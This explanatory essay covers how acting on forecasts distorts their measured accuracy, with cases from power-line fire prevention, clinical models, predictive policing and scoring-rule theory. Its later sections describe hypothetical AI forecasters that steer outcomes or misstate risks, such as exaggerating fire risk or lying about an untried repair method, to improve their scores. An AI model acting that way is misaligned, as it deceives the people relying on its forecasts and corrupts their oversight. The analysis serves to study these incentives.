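The AI makes the same forecasts in both columns. In the right-hand column, 92 alerts look like false alarms. Of these, 72 were for fires that the AI prevented and 20 were for lines that would not have burned anyway, but an inspector cannot tell them apart. If the switch never failed, the measured sensitivity would drop to zero, because every fire that year would be on a line the AI had rated safe. The AUC would be 0.45, slightly worse than ranking the lines at random.

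This asymmetry can also help the AI, because real false alarms look the same as prevented fires. An AI that predicts too many fires can claim all 92 lines without fires as successes, and the company can't refute the claim from the fire counts.

### Clinical models that look worse when they work

Hospitals already face this problem with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) warns that when such models change what clinicians do, as they should, the outcomes used to judge the models may change as a result.

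*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. In the paper's hypothetical case, a model predicts which patients with sepsis on a general ward will develop low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond to a high forecast with rapid fluids and the steroid hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, fewer of the high-risk patients develop low blood pressure than the model predicted. An evaluator who compares forecasts with outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models paired with the best treatments may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy.

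They suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians follow them closely and accuracy then falls, the fall could be a sign of success. This record helps rule out the possibility that nobody acted on the forecasts, but $r$ and $e$ remain unknown. The same pattern would appear if clinicians treated every patient flagged by a model that overestimates risk.

A model's accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to its use. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% in 2001, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% in 2011, when the actual rate was 2.8%. The researchers who analysed the data noted that anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare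 had improved, which may have made surgeons more willing to operate. Treatment aimed at the patients whom a model ranks highest would tend to lower its AUC, but EuroSCORE's AUC showed no steady decline. A widening gap between forecasts and outcomes is therefore weak evidence of prevention.

Misreading the gap can do practical harm in either direction. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) recommends, among other safeguards, automatic surveillance that triggers an update when a model's accuracy deteriorates. Updating is sensible if patients have changed, but if treatment caused the deterioration, it repeats the electricity company's retraining mistake, and clinicians may stop treating the patients who need treatment. Other models that learn from the same altered outcomes can also get worse. Vaid, who worked on a simulation study of such models,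 warned about these effects between models in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a drop in a model's measured discrimination after deployment may indicate that the model is helping, and that some models do harm while keeping good scores.

### How large the distortion can be

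Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, estimated the size of the effect with two simulations. One used a published model that makes predictions from electronic health records, with its forecasts left unchanged. When the model raised an alert for an untreated patient, they relabelled the patient, with some probability, as treated. If a relabelled patient had suffered the bad outcome, they deleted that outcome with a second probability, which represented how well the treatment worked.

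The model's true AUC was 0.86. As both probabilities approached one, the measured AUC fell to 0.24, far worse than a random ranking, because the simulated treatment had prevented the outcome in nearly everyone with a high forecast. The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity, fell from 0.36 to zero. The simulation assumes that treatment prevents the outcome, so these figures show how large the distortion could become. The distortion at a real hospital would depend on its treatments.

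The other simulation used a million synthetic patients and 100 clinicians who relied on the alerts to different degrees. Ansari and colleagues varied the weight the clinicians gave to an alert, which changed how many patients received treatment. When the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%. Errors of that size would make a true sensitivity of 50% appear as 30%, and a true positive predictive value of 50% appear as about 18%.

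Negative predictive value was not distorted, as with the power lines. Ansari and colleagues assume that the model influences treatment only through its alerts. A patient without an alert then receives the same care as they would without the model, so the outcome is a fair test of the forecast. The assumption fails if clinicians can see the underlying risk scores, or if they are reassured by the absence of an alert and treat the patient less.

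### Correcting for the treatment

Scoring the model only on untreated patients avoids outcomes distorted by treatment, but *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) explains that this introduces another bias. Clinicians do not choose at random whom to treat, so the untreated patients are not representative. If some high-risk patients go untreated, evaluators can give them extra weight. For example, when one in five patients at a certain risk goes untreated, each untreated patient can count five times. But hospitals often treat everyone above a fixed score, which leaves no untreated high-risk patients to reweight, and the power-line AI has the same kind of rule.

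Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the model prevented and add them back. They write $D$ for the bad outcome, $A$ for an alert and $CE(M)$ for the causal effect of the model, which is the event rate with the model minus the rate there would have been without it. If the model changes outcomes only by changing who gets treated, then

$$CE(M) = CE(I \mid I_{\text{post}})\,P(I_{\text{post}}) - CE(I \mid I_{\text{pre}})\,P(I_{\text{pre}}).$$

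Here $P(I_{\text{pre}})$ and $P(I_{\text{post}})$ are the shares of patients treated before and after the model's introduction, and each $CE(I \mid \cdot)$ is the average effect of treatment on those patients. The corrected positive predictive value is

$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)},$$

and the corrected sensitivity is

$$1 - \frac{P(D \mid \bar{A})\,P(\bar{A})}{P(D) - CE(M)},$$

where $\bar{A}$ means no alert.

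The company can apply this formula to its 1,000 lines. It cut no lines before it had the AI, and it now cuts 10% of them. If each cut lowers the risk of fire from 80% to 8%, the treatment effect is −0.72 and $CE(M)$ is −0.072. The corrected positive predictive value is then 0.08 + 0.072/0.1 = 80%, and the corrected sensitivity is 64%, which match the true values. If each cut instead lowers the risk from 16% to 8%, the same fire counts give a corrected positive predictive value of 16%. The formula is right in both cases, but its result depends on the treatment effect the company puts in.

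Hospitals can often estimate that effect from older data, because clinicians used the treatment before the model was introduced. Researchers compare treated and untreated patients with similar records. The comparison is valid only if there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that nothing missing from the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. For example, a doctor might give fluids to the patients who look worst to her, when the records don't capture how they looked. Treated patients will then do worse than untreated patients with similar records, so the fluids will seem less effective than they are. As a result, the correction will add back too few events, and an accurate model will still seem to overestimate risk.

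Nobody can test this assumption with the same data, because the test would require knowing what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) stresses that such assumptions are what connect the observed data to the unobserved outcomes. In the simulation by Ansari and colleagues, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones, even when something other than the model also encouraged treatment. But in every scenario, the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that only they could see. The simulation therefore shows that the correction works when the assumption holds, but not how badly it performs when clinicians use information missing from the records.

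They do derive a formula for the resulting error. If hidden confounding shifts the estimated treatment effect by an amount $b$, and by the same amount before and after the model's introduction, the error in the positive predictive value has the size

$$|b| \times \frac{|P(I_{\text{post}}) - P(I_{\text{pre}})|}{P(A)}.$$

The fraction is the number of extra treatments divided by the number of alerts. In an intensive care unit that is always full, a model can change who gets a bed but not how many people do, so the fraction is close to zero and the error is small. For the power-line AI the fraction is one, because every alert leads to a cut that nobody would otherwise have made. If the company misjudges the effect of a cut by 20 percentage points, its estimate of how often the alerts were right will also be off by 20 points. The correction is therefore most sensitive to such mistakes when a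 system always acts on its own forecasts.

Researchers have the same difficulty when a model forecasts the no-action risk directly. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that its main checks of predictive performance relied on the assumption that its estimated treatment effects were correct. Another method avoids that circularity but relies on other assumptions, which the study's data did not support.

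An AI can easily fail to choose the no-action risk as its target. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked language models to write code for predicting outcomes in child welfare, healthcare and employment, where past interventions had affected the recorded outcomes. Without guidance, five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote code that targeted the outcome without intervention in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment figure is high because that data set is well known in research on causal effects. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the effect of past interventions but the code did not account for it.

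A child-welfare model with this flaw can rate a child as low-risk because similar children did well after receiving help, and so recommend leaving the family alone. When the prompt explained in plain language how the intervention affected outcomes and how people would use the predictions, the same five models chose the right target in 448 of 450 responses. This target still requires assumptions, which the models rarely mentioned. When the prompt told them to train only on untreated cases, they named a relevant assumption in 21% of responses.

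### When there is only one catastrophe

All of these corrections start from an observed rate, such as the fire rate divided by $1-e$. Suppose an AI forecasts an 80% chance that a particular dam will collapse this month and has its operators lower the water, and the dam does not collapse. That single outcome doesn't provide a rate to correct. Engineers may have good physical reasons for believing that lower water makes a collapse less likely, but they can't measure how much less likely because they have no group of similar dams in similar danger.

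Acting on the forecast can prevent an observer from learning whether the AI was accurate. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the AI is accurate, with a true risk of 80% that lowering the water would cut by 90%, or alarmist, with a true risk of 16% that lowering the water would cut by half. Once the operators lower the water, the dam has a 92% chance of holding either way, so she should stay at 50%. If nobody had lowered the water, a collapse should have made her 83% confident that the AI was accurate, and no collapse should have made her 81% confident that it was alarmist.

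Collecting many forecasts about different catastrophes does not restore the missing rate. Each catastrophe would have its own risk and its own chance of being prevented, both unknown to the observer. There would also be very few cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a clinical model on new patients takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, and no society would let 100 dams collapse to test a forecaster. Some dangers, such as the Y2K bug that programmers worked to repair in older software before 2000, occur only once.

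Everyone would still recognize a missed catastrophe if the AI gave a dam a 1% chance of collapse, left the water high and the dam collapsed. But if the AI forecast a high risk of collapse for ten dams, the water was lowered at each and none collapsed, that outcome would have a probability of about 43% whether the AI was accurate or alarmist. The observer would still give each possibility a 50% chance.

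## How acting can make a forecaster look accurate

Acting on a forecast can also cause the opposite mistake, by making a false forecast come true. The sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Some depositors believe it and queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warned that the prophet will then cite events as proof that he was right from the start. A forecaster who had given the failure a probability of 100% would have received a perfect Brier score.

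Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. Many white trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed Black workers were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who could not join a union or find other jobs accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as confirmation. But Merton pointed out that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions began to admit Black members. The unionists could not have learned this while they were still excluding Black workers.

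Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, calls a belief self-fulfilling only if changing the belief would change the outcome. Unlike Merton, he does not require the belief to start out false. Suppose that police expect a crowd to be violent and attack it, and the crowd fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was violent beforehand, but if it would have dispersed peacefully had the police held back, their belief was self-fulfilling. Biggs adds that the people involved usually mistake the belief for an ordinary observation. The mistake is understandable because a forecaster who foresaw the failure of an insolvent bank has the same record as one whose forecast started a panic that made a bank fail.

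### Clinical models that look better when they do harm

When a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, doctors may reserve it for people a model predicts will do well. Patients with poor forecasts then go untreated and do worse, as the model predicted. If doctors instead treat those patients more, the forecasts tend to look wrong.

Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on past records gives a 9% chance to a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital does not offer ECMO and the patient dies. The same happens to similar patients. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, its forecast for such patients falls to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to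 save them, but the hospital would not find out because none of them receives it.

In that example the model forecast poor outcomes for a group of patients, and the hospital then stopped treating them. Wouter van Amsterdam and four colleagues analysed this mechanism mathematically in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They begin with a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise treating fewer of them because of the side effects. The centre decides to reserve the therapy for those likely to live longest, and it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them and the centre stops treating them.

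However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In the example, slow-growing tumours do not respond at all, so the centre has withdrawn the therapy from the only patients it was helping. The following figures, invented for illustration, assume 100 patients of each kind.

| | Centre treats everyone | Centre treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
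| Six-month survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months. The AUC rises because the model already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours lower, and withdrawing their treatment widened the gap between the two groups. A committee that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better. If the centre had treated only the patients with fast-growing tumours, it would have given half as many treatments with no extra deaths, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

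### When a model is both harmful and self-fulfilling

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group of patients if the group's outcomes are worse than they were under the earlier treatment policy. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it:

$$\text{AUC}(\pi_f) \ge \text{AUC}(\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the earlier policy, and $\pi_f$ is the new policy of treating everyone whose forecast exceeds a chosen threshold. Unlike the everyday definition, this one concerns how well the model ranks patients and also covers a model that changes nothing.

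The proofs use a deliberately simple setting in which one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, divides the patients into two groups. The earlier policy treated everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only the group with the higher forecast. Switching policies therefore changes the treatment of only one group.

Whether the AUC rises depends on the direction of the treatment's effect. Suppose the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, as an effective therapy does when the model predicts survival. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the group with the lower forecast loses the treatment and its survival falls. If the hospital used to treat no one, the group with the higher forecast gains the treatment and its survival rises. Both changes raise the AUC, so the model is self-fulfilling. If the treatment makes the predicted outcome less likely in both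 groups, the AUC falls. The direction of the change does not depend on how well the model ranked patients before the hospital used it.

Separately, the new policy is harmful if it withdraws a treatment that was helping a group or introduces one that hurts it. A model therefore meets both conditions when a hospital that used to give everyone an effective treatment now reserves it for patients with good forecasts. Doctors already do something similar in small-cell lung cancer, where they treat patients with a poor outlook less aggressively, using prognostic scores to avoid overtreating them. This harms those patients only if more aggressive treatment would have helped them, which the scores do not measure.

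In the same paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues tested how easily such models arise by comparing the AUC before and after deployment under more than 4,600 combinations of assumptions (the full calculations are in an appendix). They varied the sizes of the two groups, the difference in their prognosis, the effect of the treatment and how much that effect differed between the groups. In one group, for example, the strongest treatment they tried raised a 38% chance of the outcome to about 60%.

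Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared at many treatment effects, even when the effect was similar in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. Such models also appeared where the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case where the proofs don't establish whether the AUC will rise. The main results include only treatments that are beneficial on average, since regulators seldom approve others. The calculations show that ordinary treatment effects are enough to produce these models, but they don't measure how many hospitals use one.

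### Inferring harm from a change in the AUC

Because only one group's treatment changes, an evaluator in this setting can work out whether patients gained or lost from the earlier policy and the direction of the change in the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possible cases:

| Who receives treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
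| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre belongs in the first row. It used to treat everyone, and it kept treating patients with good forecasts the same way, so the AUC could rise only if the other patients did worse.

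The power-line AI belongs in the last row, because the company didn't cut power to any lines before it had the AI. According to the table, the fall in AUC from 0.81 to 0.53 indicates a benefit, which is correct. If power cuts instead started fires, for instance because households used candles and generators near dry grass, fires would become more common on the lines with an alert, and the AI's AUC would rise.

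The table is reliable only under the assumptions of the proofs. The earlier policy must have treated everyone or no one, but most hospitals treat only some patients. The two groups must also make up the same shares of the patients as before, and nothing else can have changed their outcomes. Suppose radiotherapy had never helped anyone at the cancer centre, and a new drug raised survival among patients with slow-growing tumours from 60% to 70% in the year the model was introduced. The AUC would rise from 0.60 to 0.65, and the table would indicate harm even though no patient was worse off.

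It also counts only the outcome that the model predicts, so it would miss any relief from side effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it to look back at a model that a hospital introduced without a proper trial, but do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

### A model that stays calibrated

Checking the model's calibration would have revealed the problem at the cancer centre, which the AUC did not. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% of them survived once the centre stopped treating them. Theorem 10 in the same paper shows that a model calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated in use only if each group either receives the same treatment as before or is unaffected by the treatment.

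The proof compares the rate of the outcome in each group before and after deployment. Let $\mu_0(x)$ be the rate in group $x$ under the earlier policy and $\mu_f(x)$ the rate under the new one. Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the rates with and without treatment, and let each policy equal 1 for a group it treats and 0 for a group it does not. Then

$$\mu_f(x) - \mu_0(x) = \big(\pi_f(x) - \pi_0(x)\big)\big(p_1(x) - p_0(x)\big).$$

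A model that was calibrated on the historical data forecasts $\mu_0(x)$. To be calibrated in use, that forecast must also equal $\mu_f(x)$. Both can hold only if the right-hand side is zero, which means that either the policy did not change for that group or the treatment has no effect on it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which stays calibrated is not useful for deciding on treatment, although hospitals would normally take continued calibration as a good sign.

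A model can lose calibration without doing harm, because a successful treatment also moves outcomes away from the forecast. If nothing else has changed, the direction of the error shows whether the new policy helped or harmed patients, since the old forecast reflects how they fared under the old policy. On that assumption, the shortfall of 20 percentage points at the cancer centre means 20 more deaths per 100 patients. If survival had risen to 60%, the same comparison would have shown a gain of 20 points.

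Retraining would destroy this evidence. The model, once fitted to the new outcomes, would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, which is correct as long as they go untreated. It would be calibrated and have the higher AUC of 0.71. An evaluator who applied Theorem 10 to the retrained model, using last year's data as the historical data, would correctly conclude that the model changes nothing compared with last year. That conclusion is unhelpful because the centre had already stopped treating those patients last year.

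The theorem also assumes that there are only two groups and that their forecasts differ. With more groups, opposite errors can cancel. Suppose two equally large groups both have a forecast of 40%, and a change of treatment raises survival to 60% in one and lowers it to 20% in the other. On average, 40% of these patients still survive, so the forecast looks calibrated even though the change affected survival in both groups.

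A more important limit is that Theorem 10 covers only a single forecast that stays the same before and after deployment, so it does not show that an AI with well-calibrated forecasts must be doing nothing. An AI can revise its forecast to account for its own action. When the power-line AI cuts the lines at risk, its with-action forecast of 8% is calibrated, and the cuts prevent 72 fires. The theorem does not rule this out, because the same forecast would have been badly wrong in the years before the AI, when 80% of such lines burned. A conditional forecast of "80% with no action, 8% with action" is correct in both periods and clearly useful.

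### Good calibration with the worst possible error

An AI's forecasts can stay calibrated while it acts usefully on them, but calibration may be a poor main test of the AI. Perdomo proved that a forecaster who randomises can always achieve calibration, but the resulting forecasts can still be about as inaccurate as possible.

His definition of calibration uses a collection of checks. Each check $c(x,p)$ gives a weight to every case according to its features $x$ and the forecast $p$. If $y$ is the outcome, the forecaster passes when the weighted errors average out to nearly zero on every check:

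$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x,p)(y-p)]\,\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

A check that gives every case a weight of 1 compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event. A check that gives windy nights a weight of 1 and other nights a weight of 0 makes the same comparison for windy nights only.

To find such forecasts, Perdomo uses existing algorithms, including one that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each new case, this algorithm adds up the errors of earlier forecasts, giving more weight to those made in similar cases and at similar probabilities. It then searches for a forecast at which this sum is zero. If there is none, it forecasts 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the sum. The total error on each check grows only with the square root of the number of cases, so the average error shrinks towards zero. This works even if an adversary chooses each outcome after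 seeing the forecast. The algorithm doesn't need a model of how its forecasts affect the world, because it only balances new errors against old ones.

Perdomo's example of a bad calibrated forecaster is an event whose probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast:

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} p + 0.01 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ p - 0.01 & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

No single forecast is correct, since $g(p)$ never equals $p$. But suppose the forecaster announces exactly 50% half the time and very slightly more than 50% the other half. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first announcement and about 49% after the second. The errors cancel, so the event happens in about half of all cases, as forecast.

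The average squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25, which is practically the worst a constant forecast could score here. A forecaster who always announced zero would be off by one percentage point, because the event would then happen 1% of the time. But its average squared error would be only 0.01, because its forecast would make the event rare and therefore easy to predict. The calibrated forecaster's error is 25 times as large because its forecasts keep the probability of the event near 50%.

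In that example, the pattern only worsens the forecaster's score, but with the power lines it leads to fires. Suppose 120 lines are equally dangerous and an AI cuts the power to a line when its forecast for that line is above 50%. The AI forecasts just above 50% for 50 of the lines (5/12) and just below 50% for the other 70.

| Forecast | Lines | What the AI does | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 50% | 50 | Cuts the power | 4 |
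| Just below 50% | 70 | Leaves the power on | 56 |
| All | 120 | | 60 |

Half of the 120 lines burn, as forecast. If the AI had cut the power to all of them, about 10 would have burned instead of 60.

An AI could develop this pattern without anyone intending it. If its developers adjusted the forecasts only to remove calibration errors, the forecasts would drift towards the threshold, as they did when the company trained on all past years together.

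Data on the fires would not help the company find a better forecast either. Perdomo proves that forecasters who pass suitable checks are performatively stable, so no alternative covered by the checks has a lower error on the same data. Here the lines have identical features and half of them burned, so 50% is the best forecast for anyone who knows only those features.

As with retraining, sorting the lines by what the AI did exposes the problem. Perdomo's guarantee doesn't cover this comparison because it applies only to checks that change smoothly with the forecast, and the AI's decision jumps from inaction to action at 50%. An inspector with a record of the AI's actions can therefore see in one year's data that acting prevents most fires, but an inspector with only the outcomes and forecasts rounded to the nearest percentage point cannot.

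### Changing the outcome and changing the record

In all these examples the action changes what happens, so the bank really fails and the untreated patients really die. Biggs's definition requires such a change, so it excludes cases where somebody merely perceives the world as matching the belief. But a forecast can also look accurate because acting on it changes which events people record.

Suppose the electricity company sends inspectors to look for dangerous faults on the lines the AI flags, and records every other line as having no fault. The company has 1,000 lines, and 300 of them have a fault. The AI flags 100 lines at random, and the inspectors find faults on 30 of them. Every fault in the company's records is therefore on a line the AI flagged. Measured against those records, the AI has a sensitivity of 100% and an AUC of 0.96, although its real AUC is 0.5.

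The AI's forecasts did not create or repair any faults, so the 270 unrecorded faults still exist, and the company could find them by inspecting the remaining lines. But when an action changes the outcome itself, no later inspection can reveal what would have happened without it.

Predictive policing is a well-known example of this problem. The software forecasts where crime will occur, police departments send patrols there, and the patrols record crimes they would otherwise have missed. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this process as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, then put it back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to return to that neighbourhood.

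The crime rates in this model stay fixed, so the patrols affect only the records. If both neighbourhoods have the same rate, the split of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on chance discoveries early on, rather than at an equal split. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, its share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. Adding crimes that residents report weakens this effect but does not remove it. Ensign and colleagues showed that the police could correct the data by giving less weight to crimes discovered in places they patrol more often.

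Later work shows that the results depend on which records the software uses. In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used survey data from Bogotá to simulate software trained only on crimes that victims report. Crimes that police discover therefore don't feed back into its forecasts. But victims in some districts report crimes less often, and the forecasts shifted away from districts with much crime and little reporting.

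*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a field experiment in Los Angeles that compared patrols guided by an algorithm with patrols guided by human analysts. The shares of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly, which gives less cause for concern about arrests. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found the company that sold the software. Because the experiment compared the two methods only with each other, it could not show whether both relied on distorted records. It was also not designed to test for a feedback loop that builds up over years of retraining.

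Patrols may reduce crime while increasing the number of crimes that the police record. Suppose that a neighbourhood has 100 crimes a month, of which the police record 30, and an AI forecasts that recorded crime will rise to 48. The police send more patrols, which prevent 20 crimes, and they record 60% of the remaining 80, which is 48. The forecast looks perfect and the patrols seem to have failed, although crime has fallen by a fifth. A survey that asked residents whether they had been victims of crime could reveal the fall, because its results would not depend on where the police had patrolled.

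## What scoring rewards when the forecaster can influence the outcome

In the examples so far, a forecaster's influence on events distorted its score as a side effect. A forecaster can also influence events in order to improve its score, because predictable events earn better scores. A scoring rule that rewards honesty when the forecaster can't affect the outcome may therefore reward steering events toward predictable outcomes when it can.

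The expected squared penalty is again $(x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, where $x$ is the forecast and $p$ is the probability of the event. An honest forecast makes the first term zero, and a forecaster with influence can also lower the second by pushing $p$ toward 0 or 1. The second term is 0.25 when the event has a 50% chance, 0.09 when it has a 10% or 90% chance, and zero when the outcome is certain. An AI can therefore earn a perfect score by forecasting that a power line won't burn and making sure it doesn't, or by forecasting a fire and then starting it.

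Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only reporting your true belief gives the best expected score) favours more extreme probabilities when the forecaster can influence the outcome. He repeats a warning from earlier work on AI safety that, in the worst case, this incentive could threaten human survival, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

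### How far the best report can be from the truth

A forecaster can improve its score by influencing the outcome through its forecast alone. In an earlier example, a false forecast that a bank had no chance of a run scored better than the correct forecast of 25%, because the false forecast made a run less likely.

The size of the error in the best-scoring report follows from the formula. If $p$ is now the published forecast and $R(p)$ the actual probability that results, the expected penalty is $p^2 - 2pR(p) + R(p)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

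$$p - R(p) = R'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The left side is the error in the best report, provided that report lies strictly between 0 and 1. On the right, $R'(p)$ measures the forecaster's influence, which is how far the actual probability moves for each point added to the forecast. For example, if a bank's chance of a run is $0.2 + 0.2p$, the correct forecast is 25%, but the best report is 16.7%, which is 6.7 percentage points below the actual chance it produces. The error is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or if the best report is 50%. In the earlier example, the health agency's only correct forecast is 50%, so honesty also gives it the best score.

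Oesterheld and colleagues proved limits on the error for any number of outcomes. Under the squared penalty, if the influence is at most $L$, the best report's error is at most $L$ times its distance from a uniform forecast, which gives every outcome the same probability. If $L$ is below 1, there is only one correct forecast, and the best report's distance from it is at most $L/(1-L)$ times its distance from the uniform forecast.

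These limits allow large errors. If a forecast of $p$ makes the chance of a run $0.24 + 0.5p$, the correct forecast is 48%, with an expected penalty of 0.2496. A forecast of zero has the lowest expected penalty, 0.24, even though the chance of a run is then 24%. The forecaster misstates a substantial risk to reduce its expected penalty by less than 0.01.

Oesterheld and colleagues also showed that cases like the health agency's are rare. If the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that a correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 also scores best. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear responses. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 from the actual probabilities and 0.15 from the correct forecast, measured as straight-line distances between lists of probabilities.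 With only two outcomes, a distance of 0.10 would be an error of about 7 percentage points.

Choosing a different scoring rule only partly helps. For an event with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that make the error as small as desired. Those rules must penalize errors far more at some probabilities than at others, and the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. In their example, an expert could earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one half. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only at probabilities where accuracy earns a large reward. For three or more outcomes, they proved that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

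A forecaster could still have an incentive to steer the outcome even if the scoring rule guaranteed correct forecasts. In the earlier bank example with three correct forecasts, 0 and 100% each earn a perfect score, while 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25. An honest forecaster can therefore improve its expected score by pushing the bank's probability of failure away from 50%, and the score gives it no reason to prefer the bank's survival to its failure.

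### A lie that nobody tests

Conditional forecasts solve part of this problem when a forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take. But the forecaster can still influence which action people choose. Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) gives an example of why this matters, which Boeken and colleagues adapted to the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

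Suppose an electricity company can repair a damaged line by method A, which works 50% of the time, or method B, which works 25% of the time. An AI forecasts the chance of success for each method, and the company uses the one with the higher forecast.

| | Honest forecaster | Misleading forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for method A | 50% | 20% |
| Forecast for method B | 25% | 25% |
| Method the company uses | A | B |
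| Actual chance of success | 50% | 25% |
| Expected score | −0.25 | −0.19 |

The misleading forecaster scores better because a repair that usually fails is easier to predict than one that fails half the time. The forecaster's only false statement is about method A, which the company never tries. About 25 of 100 repairs succeed instead of 50, and the forecasts the company can check are perfectly calibrated.

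Honest forecasting and a good score conflict in this example because the better action is also less predictable. If method A worked 90% of the time, an honest forecaster would score −0.09 on average and would have no reason to talk the company out of using it.

The same incentive encourages an AI that prevents disasters to exaggerate risk. Suppose the AI forecasts the chance that a power line will start a fire with the power on and with it off, and the company cuts the power whenever the first figure is at least 50%. For one line, the risk is 30% with the power on and 3% after an attempted cut, because the switch sometimes fails. If the AI reports both figures honestly, the power stays on and its expected penalty is 0.21. If it raises the first figure to 50%, the company cuts the power and the expected penalty falls to 0.03, because a fire is now unlikely and the AI forecast that it would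 be. The AI's record improves, while the household loses its electricity because of a claim that nobody can check.

### Why accuracy scores cannot guarantee honesty

In the repair example, the forecaster lied only about the method that the company didn't use. Theorem 2 of Boeken and colleagues covers a worse case, in which lying about the chosen action can also improve the score. It concerns ordinary scoring rules, which compare the forecast for the chosen action with the outcome. When forecasts affect the outcome only through the action, but nothing is known in advance about how they affect the choice of action, no ordinary rule can guarantee that the best score goes to a forecast that is correct for the actions people take. The theorem assumes that the rule sometimes gives a wrong forecast of an easy event a better score than a correct forecast of a hard one, as the Brier score does.

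The proof pairs an action whose outcome is easy to predict with one whose outcome is hard to predict. It constructs a decision-maker who chooses the more predictable action only after hearing a particular false forecast about it. The forecaster therefore scores better with that false forecast than with a correct one, which leads to the less predictable action and a mediocre score.

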